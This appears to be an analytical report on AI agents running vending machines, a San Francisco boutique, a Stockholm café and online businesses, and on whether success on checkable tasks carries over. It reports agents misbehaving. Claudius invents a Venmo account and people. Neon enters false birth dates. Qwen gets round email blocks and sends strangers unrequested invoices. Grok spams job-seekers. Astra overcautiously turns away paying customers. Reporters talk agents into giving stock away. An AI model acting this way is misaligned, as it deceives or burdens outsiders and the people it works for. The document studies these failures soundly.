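The agents' suspicions that they are in a test make these results harder to interpret. A suspicious agent may bargain timidly with a real supplier because it thinks the supplier is fake, or lie more freely to a fake supplier because it thinks nobody will be harmed. Its balance and honesty in the simulation are then not a safe guide to how it would behave elsewhere.

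The simulated business is also unusually simple. The $2 daily fee comes to $730 a year, and there are no wages or shop rent. An equation still simulates most customers, so hardly any try to negotiate a discount. In the original version, the clock moved only when the agent acted, so a model could take any amount of time between actions without missing a delivery or keeping a customer waiting, which isn't possible in a real business.

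*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that Andon Labs decided fairly early that simulation was not enough. The company put a real vending machine in Anthropic's office in an experiment called Project Vend, and has since given agents a shop, a café and online businesses to run. Each of the online businesses shown on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page had lost money, in a year when simulated balances tripled.

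## Running real shops, a café and online businesses

Between early 2025 and December 2026, agents ran vending machines in offices, a boutique in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and 23 online businesses, all with real money. Only the office machines are known to have made a profit. They were also the most like Vending-Bench, because their customers worked nearby and Andon Labs stocked the machines.

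### A month in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 spent about a month running a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, selling to real customers for real money. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, the agent chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from employees on Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent knowing, also acted as its wholesaler.

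The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others asked for cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came from buying a large batch of cubes and pricing them below what it had paid.

Claudius also passed up easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up.

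Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, cutting prices it had already quoted, and giving some things away, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that nearly all of Claudius's customers worked at Anthropic and so qualified for Claudius's 25% staff discount, and Claudius agreed. It announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

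Claudius was capable but brittle. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, set up a pre-order service when a customer suggested one, and refused requests for dangerous goods. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but blamed many of the failures on missing tools and loose instructions, which it thought it could fix.

### The agent that said it wore a blazer

On March 31, Claudius said it had discussed restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee of Andon Labs corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

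Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place, in which someone told Claudius that it had been altered as an April Fool's joke to think it was a person. After passing on this explanation, it went back to selling snacks.

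Anthropic doesn't know what caused this episode or why it ended. It resembles the breakdowns in the first Vending-Bench, where one false belief about a delivery led the agent to write to the FBI. The recovery is not very reassuring, because Claudius escaped one false story by inventing another, which it could do only because of the date.

### Newer models and more rules

Anthropic's December report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much more profitable business, in which weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and it had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

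The scaffold had changed as much as the model. Claudius got a database of customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Its inventory list now showed what each item had cost. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person saw every purchase before it went through.

Two other agents also joined Claudius. Clothius designed T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. Seymour Cash was supposed to act as chief executive and impose discipline. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the business more per item than a discount would have.

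Cash's motivational messages were not always accurate either. One listed a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents wrote to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite having Cash as its chief executive.

### Better models or better procedures

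Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was a simple rule that when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic.

Nobody ran Sonnet 3.7 with the new procedures or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, so the effect of the models can't be measured separately. Anthropic also notes that it changed the set-up throughout, with no clean break between the phases. But any model can avoid selling below cost much more easily when the cost is displayed next to the item, and an agent that has to look up a price before quoting it will make fewer wild guesses. These two fixes closely match the worst losses of the first phase, which suggests that the procedures deserve a large share of the credit. A newer model may still have been necessary to follow them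 consistently.

Seymour Cash was a poor check on Claudius's decisions because it ran on the same underlying model and had the same weaknesses. Clothius worked better, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate.

Anthropic's employees were also getting tired of haggling with the agent, which made its job easier. This was a third influence, separate from the model and the scaffold.

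### Onions, shoplifters and The Wall Street Journal

Employees who still wanted to trick Claudius had little trouble. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a fixed price. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign until somebody mentioned a 1958 US law that bans this kind of contract. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius without evidence that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Soon afterwards, Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to run the company, and the humans had to take the position back.

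Anthropic suspects that much of this comes from training models to be helpful, which leads them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The onion contract may be a little unfair as a test because few human shopkeepers know that law, but most would ask to see the votes.

As a harder test, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). They got it to give away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic's report does not give separate results for the two set-ups, so readers cannot tell how much the new procedures protected the agent from such manipulation.

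Customers in the newsroom were trying to break the agent, which few ordinary customers do. But on the open internet, one persistent cheat is enough to break an agent running a business, and others can copy and reuse a trick that works.

The machine at Anthropic kept improving. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) in June that after six months the machine had done so well that it became a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He sells the technology, and no person has run the machine for comparison. The business also has unusual support. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where the agents made all the business decisions while Andon Labs' staff helped with ordering and physical work for a fee.

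### The boutique with the forgotten handbook

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's prosperous Cow Hollow district. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease and asked an agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there, with internet access, a company card and a budget of $100,000. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, hired the staff and commissioned a mural. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

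The shop stocks books, games, prints, branded goods and candles. Within weeks of its opening, Bloomberg published *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

Luna's best-documented failure concerns an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna wrote an attendance policy when it hired its staff but later lost track of it. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took none of the steps the policy set out. Andon Labs finally told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

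Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Andon Labs wrote that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. If Luna found the policy once it was told to look, the text still existed and Luna had never looked for it. In that case, a scheduled reminder to reread the handbook might have prevented the problem, but better storage would not have.

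When the employee wanted to leave the shop unattended for a second snack run, Luna told them not to. It could react to an immediate incident, but it did not connect the employee's 17 late arrivals with a rule it had written in the spring. It then acted too hastily, recommending a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. That may be true, but patience with a struggling employee is not obviously a fault, and in *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, the agent had promised to work with staff before considering dismissal. Luna failed more clearly by not following a policy it had set.

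By August, the shop had made sales but no profit. In September, a reporter from the local news site SFGate visited and found no customers.

### Six thousand napkins in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm's Vasastan district in mid-April 2026. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a budget of about $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café and be friendly. Human baristas made the coffee and received their orders over Slack.

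Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes how Mona handled the opening impressively. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. The permit took two attempts because the first application included a sketch of a street that Mona had never seen.

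Mona's purchasing was much worse. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the Hall of Shame.

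Bread was a more expensive problem because the café needed a delivery every day. Some days Mona ordered too much. On other days Mona missed the supplier's deadline, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window and said that Mona completely forgot an order once the record of it had dropped out of the window. That could explain duplicate orders but not the eggs, because no earlier order would have shown whether the café had a stove. Mona may have lacked this information, which any barista would get by looking around the room, or may have had it and not used it.

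Mona also caused problems for its staff and suppliers. A barista told the news agency AFP that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Mona sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when trying to cancel an order. Willison objects that these people, and the police officers who processed the sketch, never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a person should approve any action that affects outsiders.

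In its first weeks, the café took in about $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Landymore's May 12 headline claimed that Gemini was driving the café out of business, while three days later PYMNTS published the opposite view in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Both judgments were premature, because much of the spending went to setup.

While Mona ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café spent about $15,000 with suppliers and made about $9,000 in sales. Andon Labs then switched Mona to GPT-5.5. On November 12, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café still wasn't profitable and had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

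These figures can't show whether changing the model helped, because 50 to 80 curious visitors came each day in the spring and most of them had stopped coming by November. With so few customers, a far better manager in November might have looked no more successful than a worse one in April.

### Rent, wages and location

Luna and Mona didn't choose their premises. Andon Labs signed both leases, so the agents aren't responsible for the rent or the neighbourhood. Stockholm's coffee trade is also competitive, as Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* points out, and many cafés with human managers fail in their first year.

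Fixed costs are high in both places. Luna's $100,000, spread over the three-year lease, is about $2,800 a month, less than one full-time employee earns at San Francisco's minimum wage, so the shop had to sell a lot almost immediately. The agents also couldn't save much on staff, because Andon Labs formally employs everyone at Andon Market on guaranteed pay, and Hanna Petersson said the company would have stepped in if Mona had paid badly.

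The café took in $5,700 in about three weeks from 50 to 80 visitors a day, or roughly $4 to $5 per visitor. Ten purchases at that rate bring in at most $50 a day, far less than one barista's daily wage, and careful ordering could not make up the difference.

But fixed costs don't explain the loss under Gemini, because the café would have lost money even with free premises and unpaid staff. Mona spent $15,000 on sales of $9,000. Cafés commonly aim to spend around a third of their sales on ingredients, which would have been $3,000. Some of the $15,000 probably went on equipment and on supplies that will last for years, such as the napkins.

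It is harder to tell whether location or management caused the shortage of customers. The agents chose what to sell, which affects whether people come back. According to Luna's post, visitors curious about AI would not sustain a three-year lease. Comparing two shops on the same street with similar rents, one managed by a human and one by an agent, would show how much of the shortage was due to the agent, but Andon Labs has no such comparison.

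### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench, in which agents had to invent businesses as well as run them. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a card payment service, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start sub-agents. The agents could not contact potential customers unasked. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something people couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

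All 15 businesses lost money. The figures below come from Faisal and from Andon Labs' published results for each business. Spending is calculated as revenue plus loss.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |
| Total loss | $447 | $1,013 | $1,282 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
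| Smallest and largest loss | $18 and $254 | $95 and $503 | $130 and $311 |

The total loss was $2,742, about 18% of the starting capital. This figure excludes the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs hasn't published.

Astra came first because it spent the least. It put only about $65 per business into advertising, refused to agree to any website's terms of service for its businesses, and asked people for help 21 times. It applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, even in one case where a Santa actor was available in time. Andon Labs said Astra won by calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. An agent that left its $5,000 in the bank would have lost nothing and beaten all three models.

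Fable was the only agent that sold steadily. Its permit business, Rescheck Desk, made $316 from four sales of reports that builders need for energy-code permits. It lost $134, so it must have spent about $450. Its funeral business made two sales of same-day funeral programmes for a total of $338 and lost $503. If extra orders had sold at the same prices and cost nothing more to deliver, Rescheck Desk would have needed two more to become profitable, and the funeral business three more.

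Neon was the most independent agent and completed tasks that the others passed to a person. But it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not have yet. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it a false statement about identity.

### How close Fable came to breaking even

Every sale came through Google Ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with around 4% for typical businesses run by people. Fable's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which would have produced 26 sales at the 4% rate. With the same mix of products, those 26 sales would have brought in about $1,640, against $1,711 in spending.

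On those assumptions, an ordinary human conversion rate would have cut Fable's loss from $203 per business to about $14. Fable would have ranked first but still not made a profit. This supports Andon Labs' judgement that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close, at least for an agent that spends money on finding customers. It also suggests that Fable's main weakness was persuading visitors to buy. Poor websites, unfamiliar brands or products that few people wanted could explain this, but 11 sales are too few to tell which.

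The ranking is uncertain. The gap between Astra and Fable is about 1.3 times its standard error, so running another five businesses with each agent could easily reverse it. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss falls to $128. Astra's lead over Neon is about three times its standard error and less likely to be luck, but it mostly reflects how much each agent spent.

The 77-hour run at the start of the Christmas season gave agents time to spend money on advertisements but was too short for repeat orders or recommendations. Ranking agents by profit after three days therefore favours whichever invests least. The change in sales per dollar of advertising from the first day to the third would be a more useful measure, because an improvement would show an agent learning from its results.

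### Spam, invoices and forty hours of sleep

Bottleneck Labs, a company that runs agents with real money and unlocked computers, got worse results in most respects. Its first trial gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing iPhone app called GutCheck, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. According to the company's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent made some good changes to the code and then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Bot detectors kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta.

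The agent then paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 users and set up the campaign so that the testers had an incentive to buy the app. It also sent unwanted emails to people who were testing the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, ending at zero. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, but there was no new revenue. The company's headline reports a $447 loss, but only $99.50 left the accounts. The rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

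The scaffold caused some of this. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken, which Bottleneck Labs had not known beforehand, and the session for the second card had expired. The agent made mistakes too. It logged back in with the wrong email address, and it failed to notice that Chrome had used up the computer's memory. The resulting crash wasted three hours.

The second trial, published in September 2026, gave each of seven models $300 and a computer for 72 hours, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2,797 emails and earned no revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents spent about $360 of their capital, and running the models cost another $2,800.

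Qwen 3.8 built a service that checked public software projects for problems and sent the owners free reports. When its email provider cut it off, it bought an account with another, which soon blocked it too. It then used the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices to customers itself, to send strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

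Grok 4.5 collected email addresses from a forum thread where people were looking for work and offered them a paid service for rewriting CVs. One of them complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Grok also sent invoices when it reached its email limit, though only for $81.

Most of the other agents did too little. Almost every agent spent most of its time asleep, having told the scaffold to wake it later, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Repeated waiting had nearly disappeared from the best runs of Vending-Bench. An agent that skips to the next morning in Vending-Bench finds that customers have bought something, but waiting achieves nothing for a new business with no customers.

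A company wrote these accounts of its own product demonstrations to attract attention, and its staff chose which incidents to describe. However, it has published the full records of the second trial, so outsiders can check that account. The zero revenue is weak evidence that the agents built poor websites, because all seven together attracted only 11 genuine visitors, and at a 4% conversion rate even an excellent website would probably have sold nothing. The trial is better evidence of how the agents behaved when they couldn't reach customers by ordinary means.

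MMM-Bench's rules prohibited unrequested messages, and no spam appears in its published results. Its models were also newer, so the rule may not fully explain the difference. It is still an easy precaution, and the instruction to make as much money as possible included no such rule.

### No human control group

No people did the same job for comparison, so none of these losses can be attributed to AI with much confidence. Few founders would turn a profit within 77 hours of having an idea, and a person told to make money from $300 in three days might well end up with less. MMM-Bench's closest equivalent to a human comparison is the 4% conversion rate, which comes from established businesses as well as new ones.

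A proper control would give perhaps 20 people the same $1,000, tools, rules and 77 hours. If most of them lost between $100 and $300, Fable's result would be ordinary. If a third made money, the agents would be clearly worse than people at this task. The experiment should also count the cost of people's labor and agents' tokens, because three days of a founder's work costs far more than most agents' tokens.

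The physical shops have a different weakness. There is only one boutique and one café, each run by one agent, so a bad location or a difficult employee can decide the result. The length of these trials partly makes up for this, because they can reveal problems that only appear after months, such as a forgotten handbook.

### Why success in simulation did not carry over

Success in simulated vending carried over to real vending. Newer models made more money in Vending-Bench, and Anthropic's vending machines also became profitable, although with the help of new procedures and people who rescued the agents from bad decisions. The agents failed in businesses that needed things the simulation provides automatically.

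Customers are the most important of these. Vending-Bench uses an equation to generate buyers every day, and a sensible price is enough to sell to them. MMM-Bench agents had to pay for every click, and the café lost visitors once the novelty wore off. An agent can be excellent at bargaining with wholesalers and still not know how to persuade strangers to buy.

Real businesses also often have to prove that a person is behind them. The agents met bot detectors, birth-date fields, terms of service and card checks, none of which exist in the simulated business. Astra stopped at them, Neon invented answers, and Qwen looked for a way around them. These obstacles partly reflect today's internet rather than the agents' abilities, and a shop owner could quickly remove some of them by opening the accounts personally.

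Agents in real deployments also deal with people who want something from them. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists susceptibility to manipulation and poor long-term planning among the problems that Andon Labs' deployments revealed. Simulated suppliers lie too, but they follow a script, whereas the journalists could learn from each other's attempts and keep trying all day.

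Some of the contrast between simulated and real results comes from differences in the models and conditions. The boutique and the café ran on models that were not the best available by late 2026, so their results can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's $15,500 in simulation. The comparison is fairer for Fable 5.2, because the same model made money in the simulation and lost about $200 per business in three days of running real ones. But the simulated agent had a year, and it began with a machine and a product that people already bought. After three days, it too would normally have spent part of its $500 on drinks that had not yet arrived.

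## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to other work

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked out with Claude. The hypothesis, a claim about the prime numbers, had gone unproved since 1859. Ten days after the release, Claude Fable 5.2 began losing money on funeral programmes. The proof needed far more correct steps than a year of running a shop, so length alone can't explain why agents do so badly in business.

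A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but a shopkeeper learns whether an order was sensible only when the goods sell or spoil. METR's time horizons come almost entirely from work that a program can score. The optimists' case therefore depends on how far progress on such work carries over to work that a program can't score.

### A compiler, 123 libraries and a famous proof

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) reports that the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. Their compiler could build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

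Each agent claimed a job by writing a small file, worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes and then started again with an empty context window. No agent had to remember the whole project, because the code, the notes and the failing tests showed what was left to do.

Carlini mostly left the agents alone but worked hard on the tests. When the agents first tried to build Linux, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then gave Claude's compiler a random selection of the files and had GCC, an established compiler, handle the rest, which was most of them. If the build failed, the problem was in the files given to Claude's compiler, so different agents could work on different bugs. Few jobs have a reference as good as GCC; Mona, for example, had no other, well-run café to compare its orders with.

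The compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. The company Cursor got a worse result in January, when hundreds of its agents spent about a week writing more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Outside developers complained that the first published version did not compile. Being able to check code helps only if someone requires the agents to pass the check.

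Claude's work on software libraries used proofs, which are a stricter check than tests because they cover every input within the theorem's scope instead of particular ones. In a project that Anthropic ran with its partner Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. The comparison is loose because the new proofs cover narrower properties. One of them rules out memory errors in single-threaded test programs, for inputs up to a set size.

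The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and a 76,000-line version followed within the week. Alpöge steered the approach for much of the way, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz). So an expert guided the proof, a researcher designed the compiler's tests, and two companies set up the work on libraries. None of these agents had to decide what was worth doing, whereas an agent founding a business must.

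### How a checker keeps errors from compounding

Suppose an agent has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. It states the theorem in Lean, which displays what remains to be proved. The agent then tries to rewrite n² + n as n(n − 1). Lean cannot make the two sides match, so it rejects the line and displays the equation that failed. The agent corrects this to n(n + 1), and Lean accepts it. Next the agent splits the problem into cases for even and odd n, and Lean lists both as unfinished. The proof is complete only when the list is empty and the proof contains no placeholder for a missing step.

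The wrong sign lasted for one step, and nothing depended on it. In Miranda's two-state model, such a check makes repair almost certain for every error it can detect.

Checking each step makes an agent far more reliable on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right nine times in ten and nobody checks, it has practically no chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the agent may try each one up to ten times, its chance of getting stuck at any given step is one in ten billion. It then completes all 1,000 steps 99.99999% of the time and needs about 1.1 attempts per step on average.

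That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that a correct step exists. An agent can try to prove a false statement forever, learning from Lean only that each attempt failed. Choosing a promising route is a separate skill, which is why Alpöge's guidance mattered. Lean also checks only the theorem as written, so readers still have to check that the few lines stating the result express the Riemann hypothesis, though they don't have to read the 17 million lines.

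Software tests work the same way but miss more. As the C compiler grew, new features kept breaking old ones until Carlini set the tests to run automatically on each change. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that agents recover from mistakes far more often in software than in computer use.

Mathematics without such a check looks more like other work. On October 6, OpenAI released results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts the same day. Lean would have rejected the line with the sign error before other work could depend on it.

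### Code that passes its tests but that nobody would merge

A clean way to test whether success carries over is to judge the same work in two ways, as METR did in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025). An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects that took people 1.3 hours on average. It passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them. A person then reviewed the code as a whole and found none of it ready to merge into the projects.

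The most common problems were inadequate tests written by the agent, missing documentation and poor formatting. Even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task. The study covered one model on 18 tasks, so the model's true rate of mergeable code could have been as high as about 15%. METR still cites the result as a reason not to equate an eight-hour time horizon with the ability to do a day of professional work.

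METR followed with a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pieces of code that agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the automatic tests. That figure allows for their own inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

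The agents also had one attempt, while a human contributor can read the maintainer's comments and try again. Many of the rejected changes might have been accepted after one more revision. The study is therefore better evidence of how much checking agents' code needs than of what agents can do. A company that merged every change that passed the tests would still accept a lot of code its own maintainers would refuse.

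### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that matter for AI research but have no tests to pass. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

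Newer models produced better designs, however. METR rated designs by the previous year's best models "clearly below the bar" and those by Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The better rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can be competent but still not one a busy researcher would choose to run.

In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated and in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest is scored by training time. On the arguments, a model can lose points by disagreeing with raters who are mistaken, so a low score may not always reflect poor judgment.

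There are too few of these tasks to show a trend. Faisal quotes METR's Matt Putz saying that judgment-laden tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor welcomed the tasks and was not surprised by the results. The results count against the idea that an agent that can do a week of programming can do a week of any other work. But performance went from clearly below the bar to borderline in one year, so it has not obviously stopped improving.

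### Freelance projects and office documents

Two larger benchmarks rely on people to judge the work, and their results point in opposite directions.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, videos and games. Half had taken a professional more than about 11 hours. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, reached 3.75%. Both results are too old to be much of a guide to GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

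Poor vision, as distinct from poor judgment, also partly explains the low scores. Many of the projects require vision, and METR (2026) found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because of poor perception. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. Better vision also finally enabled Claude to finish Pokémon Red.

GDPval, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, covers documents from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs, spreadsheets and care plans. Experts compare a model's document with a professional's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons at launch. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 83.0%.

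GDPval is the best evidence that progress carries over, because it includes work that no program can score, such as a care plan, and the scores still rose very quickly. But each GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and ends with one finished document. Nobody changes the request halfway through, and nothing the model writes can cause problems days later. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both fell short in Hong's test of real work at Epoch AI.

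So work that is hard to check can still suit current models, as long as it is short and well described. Running the shops and online businesses was neither short nor well described.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI has published figures on a middle case, real research work in which some results are easy to check and others are not. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated November 18, covers tasks that its researchers gave to agents. The Rundown AI reports the company's estimates of how many tasks agents completed without anyone stepping in:

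| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, but the tasks changed during those seven months. These gains would exaggerate the models' progress if researchers learned which tasks to hand over, and understate it if they became more ambitious and handed over harder ones.

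The results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*) but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for serving models to users. Writing serving code is programming, so the results don't divide simply between programming and other work.

Speed of feedback may explain the difference better. A training run constantly produces new measurements, and monitoring one consists of many short checks. Serving code must be correct and fast on particular hardware, within a large system that other people keep changing. A quick test can easily miss a fault that appears only under heavy use. OpenAI's percentages fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the two kinds of task may also differ in length.

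People still direct much of the work. An earlier report from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

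Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about agents' judgment and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, the next major version. A few interviews are weak evidence, but they concern the kind of work that METR's judgment tasks are meant to measure.

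### Where the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps come from

Ramez Naam used the internal data to challenge METR's chart. Naam estimated the task length at which agents inside each company succeed 80% of the time, then estimated what METR's chart would predict for the same models. The predicted length was 33 times the internal estimate for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Comparing the companies' data with the best model of September 1 instead gives ratios of 133 and 177, but part of that gap comes from comparing different models.

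OpenAI agrees about the direction of the gap, reporting that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the tidier ones in METR's original suite. Readers can roughly reproduce Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI, which Faisal gives as 16 minutes, from the table above. A curve of METR's shape through the two October percentages, with each range of task lengths placed at its geometric midpoint, has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

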